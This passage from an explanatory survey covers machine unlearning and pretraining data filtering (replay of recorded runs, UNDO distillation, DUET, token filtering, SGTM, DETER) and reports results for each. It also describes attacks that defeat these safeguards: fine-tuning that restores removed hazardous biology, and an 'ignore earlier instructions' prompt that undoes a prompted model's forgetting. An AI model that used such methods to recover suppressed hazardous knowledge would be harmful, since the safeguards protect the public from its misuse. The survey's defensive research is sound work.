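MSA can use a fairly old checkpoint. OLMo-2-7B had pretrained on about four trillion tokens before it was trained on data about the authors. MSA preserved 85% of the answers about retained authors with a checkpoint from 3.7 trillion tokens, 82% with the checkpoint taken immediately before training on the author data, and 64% with one from 0.5 trillion tokens.

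Using a checkpoint that predates the unwanted text matters more. Rezaei and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on *TOFU* and then on 20 million tokens of web text. The unlearned model was statistically indistinguishable from the reference (p = 0.70) when they used a checkpoint from before *TOFU*, but clearly different (p ≈ 10⁻⁹) when they used one from between the two stages. A developer therefore has to know when each document first entered training, and there is no clean checkpoint for text that appears from the beginning.

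### Replaying a recorded training run

Abdullah X aims for exact deletion without splitting the model. If the developer has recorded every choice that affected training, a computer can repeat the run with the deleted examples neutralised. Training proceeds in microbatches, small groups of examples whose gradients the program adds up before it updates the weights. For each one, the system writes a 32-byte record containing:

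- a tag for checking which examples it held,
- the random seed,
- the learning rate,
- the number of the weight update it belongs to,
- its size and whether it is the last one in that update,
- a checksum to detect corruption.

A separate file lists the examples' identifiers in order. The system also saves checkpoints of the weights and of the optimiser's running averages, which affect later updates.

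When a deletion request arrives, the program finds the first update that used any of the deleted examples and loads the latest checkpoint from before it. It then repeats the run from that checkpoint on a copy of the training data without those examples. Wherever the record lists a deleted example, the program inserts dummy text and multiplies its loss by zero, so the retained examples keep their original positions, seeds and learning rates.

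Giving a deleted example zero weight leaves the influence of the others unchanged only because the program adds up the losses instead of averaging them. In an average over four examples, each counts for a quarter, and deleting one would raise the others to a third. The program also skips an update if all its examples have been deleted, because the optimiser would otherwise still change the model's weights using its running averages.

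To test the system, Abdullah X ran the same training twice, once on the original data with the deleted slots set to zero and once on the copy without the deleted examples. The test on the largest model, Pythia 2.8B, deleted 1,013 of 20,256 examples, and all 2,775,208,960 parameters matched bit for bit, as did the optimiser state. Pythia 160M also matched exactly for four different patterns of deletion, as did a one-billion-parameter Llama model after the deletion of 400 *TOFU* examples. The two runs shared most of their code, so an error in that code could have affected both without causing a mismatch.

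An exact match also depends on how the developer chooses to retrain without the deleted data. In all four tests, Pythia 160M ended with different weights when the program packed the remaining examples into new batches instead of leaving empty slots. Both methods exclude the deleted data, and neither is more correct. A claim of an exact match is therefore about a specified procedure, and Thudi and colleagues think an outsider can audit only unlearning claims of this kind.

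Exact deletion may not change a model's answers much. In the *TOFU* test, scores on the forget set hardly changed after deletion. The learning rate was very low, and Abdullah X did not measure how the base model answered before it was trained on the authors in the test, so the model may have learned little about them. The recorded runs also began from pretrained models, so if a deleted article was in the pretraining data too, the replay leaves that earlier influence in place.

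### Why replay can cost as much as retraining

The records take up little space. For Pythia 2.8B they came to 4.1 MB, or 0.037% of the size of one checkpoint, but a developer also has to store many checkpoints. Computation is the bigger drawback. Replaying the deletion on the same model took almost as long as the original run, 3,136 seconds compared with 3,183.

This follows from where the first deleted example is likely to fall. Suppose a run uses each example once and $k$ deletions are spread over it at random. They divide the run into $k+1$ stretches, which by symmetry have the same average length. The first deletion therefore falls on average at $1/(k+1)$ of the run, and the program has to replay the remaining

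$$1-\frac{1}{k+1}=\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

Deleting one example requires replaying half the run on average, deleting nine requires 90%, and deleting 99 requires 99%. These figures assume a checkpoint immediately before the first deleted example, so real replays take longer. If training makes five passes through the data, every example first appears in the first fifth of the run, so even a single deletion requires replaying about 90% on average.

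Replay takes less computation when the deleted examples come late in training. For a request covering examples near the end, replay had to repeat 41% of Pythia 160M's updates, and more frequent checkpoints would have reduced this share. A company could therefore train last on the data it is most likely to have to delete.

The method works only on models whose training was recorded, which rules out most existing models. It also needs the same software and type of processor as the original training. Abdullah X demonstrated it only on single processors, while developers pretrain large models on thousands. The tests also did not cover successive deletion requests. After each request, the developer would have to discard every checkpoint that the deleted data had influenced, because those checkpoints would still contain its influence.

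### Distilling a suppressed model into a fresh one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first apply an ordinary weight update, accepting that it only suppresses the targeted knowledge. They then distil the updated model (the teacher) into a second network (the student). The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it should not acquire knowledge that the teacher has but never expresses.

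They first showed that matching a retrained model's outputs, even nearly perfectly, does not show that the information has left the weights. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a reference model on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions on both languages were almost the same as the reference's. When they trained it on Korean again, it relearned the language much faster than the reference learned it. A student that began with random weights and imitated the same reference learned Korean about as slowly as the reference.

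In practice there is no such reference to imitate, so the researchers made their teachers with gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes predictions on forget-set text as uncertain as possible. They also tested a larger model that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Each attack consisted of 500 training steps at ten learning rates, and they counted the attacker's best result. Distilled students always relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to models trained on filtered data. RMU did less well on arithmetic. Its teacher had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right, and a student can inherit both faults.

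Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce this, Lee, Foote and colleagues reset the suppressed model only partly:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N .$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of −0.2 give $0.4\times0.5-0.06\times0.2=0.188$, so the reset mostly shrinks the weights. The damaged model then learns from the suppressed one until it regains at least 95% of its performance on the retained material or has gone through the pretraining data once. This method is called UNDO.

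More damage made the forgotten ability harder to restore but lengthened the repair. At $\alpha=0.6$, the repair took about 35% of the pretraining data for the language task and 20% for arithmetic. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% of the compute. That figure counts training steps. Running the teacher at each distillation step adds about a third to the computation, which would leave a saving of a fifth at best. The method needs much less labelling than filtering does, since the initial update needs labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

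UNDO gave weaker results on a more realistic model, Gemma-2-2B, with WMDP. It again slowed relearning, but other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well. MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 49% at $\alpha=0.25$ and to 25%, chance level, at $\alpha=0.6$. The researchers blame too little repair, because they distilled on 300 million tokens and Gemma-2-2B had originally trained on two trillion. If it needed 35% of that corpus, as the small language model did, the repair would take over 2,000 times as much text. A developer with the original data could plausibly do this, but nobody has shown it at that scale.

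Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so suppressing the unwanted content in the large model first would add little cost. This would not be exact deletion, because the large model was trained on the deleted data and its outputs may still carry some of that data's influence.

### DUET: distilling a prompt

*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) also uses distillation, but to make a model behave without a prompt as it would with one. The teacher gets a prompt telling it to answer as if it had never known about Harry Potter, and the student is the same model without the prompt. For each question, the student learns to match the teacher's scores for the thousand most likely tokens at the start of the answer. The student then becomes likely to refuse even though it has no prompt.

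The method needs only questions, not their answers. For Harry Potter, 100 questions to forget and some to retain totaled about 2,200 tokens, compared with 1.4 million for the full novels. On 500 test questions, the overlap between a 3B Llama model's answers and the correct ones fell from 40.0 to 6.0, while its MMLU accuracy stayed at 61.5%. On retained questions, the overlap fell from 84.3 to 78.3.

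Moving the instruction into the weights also protects it from other instructions. When Zhong and colleagues told the prompted teacher to ignore its earlier instructions, its score on the forgotten questions rose from 4.5 to 37.6, while DUET's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. The refusals partly carried over to a test in which the model had to continue a passage. Overlap fell from 26.5 to 7.1, but performance on passages to keep also fell, from 65.8 to 55.3.

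DUET's student starts with the original weights intact, whereas UNDO damages them first. In the Korean experiment, a student that kept its original weights relearned Korean quickly, even though it had been trained to imitate a model that never knew the language. DUET probably has the same weakness, because its teacher still has the knowledge and is only prompted not to use it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a model has lost its knowledge or only refuses to answer. DUET is therefore best understood as a form of weight-updating unlearning that needs few resources and has a good training target.

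### Which objections these methods answer

Each method answers some of the objections to weight updates and adds requirements of its own.

| Method | Objections it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SISA and S³T | Leftover information, and damage from pushing weights away from the data | Separated data, many models or adapters, and some loss of accuracy |
| Replay | The same, and it gives an auditor a definite procedure to check | Complete records, many checkpoints, and often almost a full run |
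| MSA | The cost of retraining, and some of the damage | A checkpoint from before the data, with no guarantee of removal |
| Distillation after unlearning | Easy recovery of the content, and the need to label a whole corpus | Pretraining text and a large share of the original compute |
| DUET | Cost, and the difficulty of collecting answers to forget | A good prompt, with the knowledge probably still in the weights |

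The exact methods, like full retraining, still require finding every copy of the data. Distillation doesn't when the target is a whole subject, because the forget set needs only enough examples for the first update to suppress the rest of the subject.

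## Keeping content out or apart during pretraining

The methods above all deal with a model that has already learned the unwanted content. A developer who has not yet begun pretraining can try to keep the model from learning it. If the training data contains nothing about a subject, the finished model is the retrained reference that weight updates try to imitate. The hard part is recognising the subject in trillions of tokens, and much of the research concerns the text a developer misses.

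### Removing documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack the hazardous biology that WMDP tests, and designed a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from WMDP's biology papers. It keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms.
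2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges hazardous.

Almost 92% of the documents passed the blocklist, so the classifier had few documents to check, and running it took about 0.8% of the computation used for training. In the main stage of pretraining, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the documents. They tried the classifier only on the higher-quality text at the end of training, where it reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

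The filtered models scored close to chance on WMDP's biology questions when the researchers compared the probabilities of the written-out answers, and they showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge. After the researchers fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the biology papers, over about 10,000 steps, their scores improved but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues note that attackers can consistently undo safeguards added after training within several hundred steps. One such safeguard is circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted subject. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text defeated circuit breaking but did not restore the missing biology knowledge in the filtered models.

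### What a filter gets wrong

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents (its recall), but that only 44% of the documents it removes are hazardous (its precision). At those rates, a filter would catch 980 of 1,000 hazardous documents and also remove about 1,250 harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues link these figures to the loss of over 8% of the training data, but the blocklist alone removed that share, so the figures may describe the blocklist and not the trained classifier.

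A developer can raise precision by removing only the documents with the highest scores, but then more of the hazardous text stays in the training data. These misses may be more serious for larger models because they learn more from each example.

### Removing single tokens

Some documents are only partly about the unwanted subject. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from scattered phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite this as a reason to filter tokens instead of documents. They wanted to remove medicine but keep related subjects such as biology. In their web corpus, only 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. In the documents their document classifier marked as medical, only half the tokens were medical.

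They labelled sample texts using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can describe, and trained a classifier on the labels that takes less compute to run. They then filtered in two ways. With loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the original token isn't in the context either.

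The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how much medical learning filtering had prevented by estimating the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, removing tokens was equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of over 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering documents. The 7,000 figure appears to be an extrapolation. If training text grows in proportion to model size, a 61-million-parameter model takes about 1/900 of the largest model's computation, so the equivalent unfiltered model would be smaller than any in the main series.

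The filtered models also answered medical questions badly. When asked how adults get botulism, one model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on subjects less related to medicine.

Rathi and Radford measured durability by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. Models with 1.8 billion parameters needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering as after RMU.

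After refusal training, the model pretrained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it still answered ordinary ones. Some researchers had worried that a model trained without data on a subject couldn't learn to refuse questions about it. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that token filtering makes refusal easy to learn because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

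When the researchers flipped labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. In larger models, a more aggressive filtering threshold compensated for a poor classifier but somewhat impaired everything else the models learned. Leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made filtering about ten times less effective.

### Confining a subject to marked parameters

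A developer can also let the model learn the subject, but only in a part of the network that can later be deleted. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a general method for this. For each training example, a mask multiplies the gradients in different parts of the network, usually by one or zero, and so determines which parts learn from it. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM), which works as follows:

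1. Before training, the developer marks a few parameters in every layer for the unwanted subject. In the largest experiment these were one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units in the block that processes each token.
2. A classifier sorts the training data into text that is clearly about the subject, text that clearly isn't, and an unlabelled remainder.
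3. On text about the subject, the program computes all the gradients as usual and then sets those of the unmarked parameters to zero. Only the marked parameters learn from it.
4. On text that is clearly about something else, the program temporarily sets the marked parameters to zero. The rest of the network has to learn to work without them.
5. On unlabelled text, the whole network trains normally.
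6. After training, the developer sets the marked parameters to zero for good.

Some text about the subject will always end up in the unlabelled remainder, where nothing stops it from changing the whole network. In practice, most of what the model learns from it still goes into the marked parameters. A simplified network shows why. If the output is a weighted sum of the units' activations, the gradient for the weight $w_i$ of unit $i$ is

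$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i}=e\,a_i,$$

where $e$ is the error in the output and $a_i$ is the unit's activation. Suppose the subject is Spanish. The labelled examples have already taught the marked units to respond to Spanish, so on an unlabelled Spanish story a marked unit might have an activation of 4 and an unmarked one 0.2. The same error then changes the marked unit's weight twenty times as much. The marked units also predict some of the Spanish correctly, which leaves a smaller error for the others to learn from. *Gradient Routing* called this effect absorption.

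Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a 64-million-parameter model they had trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. With all masks switched off, Spanish text changed the marked parameters much more, relative to their size, than English text did. Both languages produced updates of similar size in the unmarked parameters, so update size doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish stayed in those parameters.

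Only a small amount stayed. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the researchers zeroed the marked parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This proportion fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters. A filter that missed the same stories would have left all 144 million tokens in ordinary training.

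### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The more realistic test used a model with 254 million parameters and the English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. A classifier assigned one topic to each article, so articles labelled as medicine or chemistry still contained a good deal of biology. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

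They expressed each loss of knowledge as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means the unfiltered model could have reached the same performance with 38% less computation. The last column gives the number of biology tokens an attacker needed to restore the model to the unfiltered model's performance on biology.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
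| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

SGTM was as durable as the strict filter and kept more of the related subjects. It slowed the learning of everything else, by an amount that Shilov and colleagues report as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The penalties for the filters are negative because those models were trained on other articles in the time saved.

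Some of the removal may be superficial. The researchers compared SGTM with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general ability. SGTM at first relearned biology faster than the model with the weak filter, but later the two relearned it at the same pace.

In principle, one SGTM training run produces two models. A developer could give vetted biologists the version with the marked parameters intact and everyone else the version without them. But with the settings above, the full version learned biology poorly, with a penalty of 85%. Looser masking reduced that penalty to 30%, but the penalty after deletion also fell, to 88%, so more biology remained in the public version.

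### Training against the subject during pretraining

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of the documents removed by filtering for gradient ascent during pretraining. Its subject is also medicine. Glarou and Jaggi first removed the fifth of the corpus that a classifier rated most medical, which caught 99% of the medical documents at a precision of 45%. They kept the top-rated quarter of the removed text as a forget set. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered corpus, they took one gradient ascent step on the forget set, with a learning rate three to five times as high.

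This adds about 2% to the computation. It also uses up to 50% more memory, because the optimiser needs separate running averages for the two kinds of step. When Glarou and Jaggi used the same averages for both kinds, the damage spread to biology. In a model with 113 million parameters, the loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6, compared with 0.57 with separate averages.

The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical papers an attacker needed before each model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

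| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The benefit of gradient ascent seems to depend on when it is applied. Glarou and Jaggi also applied it to a finished 521-million-parameter model that had been pretrained on filtered data, using the same documents and a penalty to protect other abilities. The attacker then needed only 6% more tokens than after filtering alone, whereas gradient ascent during pretraining raised the requirement more than thirteenfold. It also did little general damage, although the same objective often wrecks a finished model. They suggest that the ordinary training steps in between keep rebuilding useful predictions.

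The method somewhat reduced performance on biology. In the largest model, the loss on biology exam answers was 0.59 above the unfiltered model's, compared with increases of 0.44 for filtering alone, 1.01 for token filtering and 1.13 for RMU. A classifier mistake is also more serious with this method than with filtering, because the program may train the model against a harmless document instead of just leaving it out.

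### Why the comparisons with RMU don't line up

RMU looks worse than filtering in Shilov and colleagues' test and better than filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's because they applied it to different models. Shilov and colleagues used RMU in place of a filter, on a model trained on all of Wikipedia, including biology. Glarou and Jaggi used it on a model whose training data they had already filtered, so their figure of 0.15 million tokens measures what RMU adds to filtering. The two results don't contradict each other, but the ratio of 92 million to 13 million for SGTM isn't comparable to the ratio of 2.09 million to 0.15 million for DETER.

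The token counts aren't comparable either. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker used the fastest learning rate they could find and about 41,000 tokens per step, so their most durable model held out for about 51 steps. The RMU model that Shilov and colleagues call brittle held out for 50 steps of 260,000 biology tokens each. The two tests also used different corpora, subjects and model sizes.

Glarou and Jaggi's measure of recovery can also overstate how much knowledge an attacker restores, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning how such papers are written. In their 521-million-parameter model with only a document filter, fine-tuning closed the whole gap in predicting medical papers. Yet the loss on medical exam answers was still 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, up from 1.37 before fine-tuning, so by this second measure the attacker had restored no medical knowledge.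 This helps explain why filtering withstands only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning in *DETER* but 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions.

Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that even 300 million tokens isn't a large obstacle, since anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

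### Small models and stand-in subjects

None of these experiments removed a real weapons capability from a frontier model. The largest models had 6.9 billion parameters, and the topics were Spanish, medicine, general biology and WMDP's proxy questions. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, because the models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP.

All three approaches worked better on larger models, within the range of sizes tested. Token filtering suppressed proportionally more medical knowledge, SGTM leaked less, and DETER took more fine-tuning to undo. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few training examples that slip through or from a few examples in its prompt.

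Filtering may also work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts.

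### When the prompt supplies what the filter removed

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about abstracts from the hazardous biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

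O'Brien (2026), the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, has since written on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is insufficient for models with public weights and that the paper may have presented it too favorably. The paper had played down attacks through search tools on the grounds that a person who could find the documents could read them without a model's help. O'Brien now thinks this underestimated how much a capable AI agent helps even someone who already knows the field.

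In a discussion of the original results, a reader raised the concern that a model might work out the missing instructions from the general science it has kept, a problem Bogen and colleagues illustrate with school chemistry. The 6.9-billion-parameter models may have been too weak to do this.

### Deciding before training

A developer using any of these methods has to know what to exclude before pretraining begins. A filter takes little compute to run, but if a subject turns out to be dangerous a year later, the developer has to pretrain again to filter it out. SGTM avoids a second pretraining run only for subjects whose parameters the developer marked in advance.

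These methods are unsuitable for individual deletion requests because they must be in place during training. If Ilse Brandt, the fictional physiotherapist in Graz, asks for deletion after the model is in service, the developer can add her name to the filter for the next model, but the present one is unaffected. Zeroing marked parameters would not help, because the developer reserved none for her data. Shilov and colleagues mention a related method by Ghosal and others that confines the memorisation of specific examples to certain parameters, but it must also be in place during training. A developer could reduce the number of later requests by removing as much personal data as possible before training.

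The boundary of the subject is also hard to draw. The strict Wikipedia filter removed two thirds of the effective training in medicine, chemistry and earth science to catch the biology they contained. The overlap is probably greater in cybersecurity, since finding a flaw in a program is part of both attacking and repairing it. O'Brien has said that removing knowledge of cyberattacks without harming ordinary programming ability is plausibly difficult.

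### Developers that filter

Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. Shilov and colleagues also describe the practice as increasingly common, citing sources that include OpenAI's documents on its deep research system and its gpt-oss models, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's technical report on Gemma 3, and Meta's announcement of Llama 4. These citations show that filtering is an accepted practice, but not how much each company removes or how well the filtering works.

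In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which draws on Reuters, the company removed cybersecurity data from both the training corpus and the environments in which the model later practised tasks. The model scored 81% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. O'Brien considers this a weak result. The filtered model still outperformed its predecessor.
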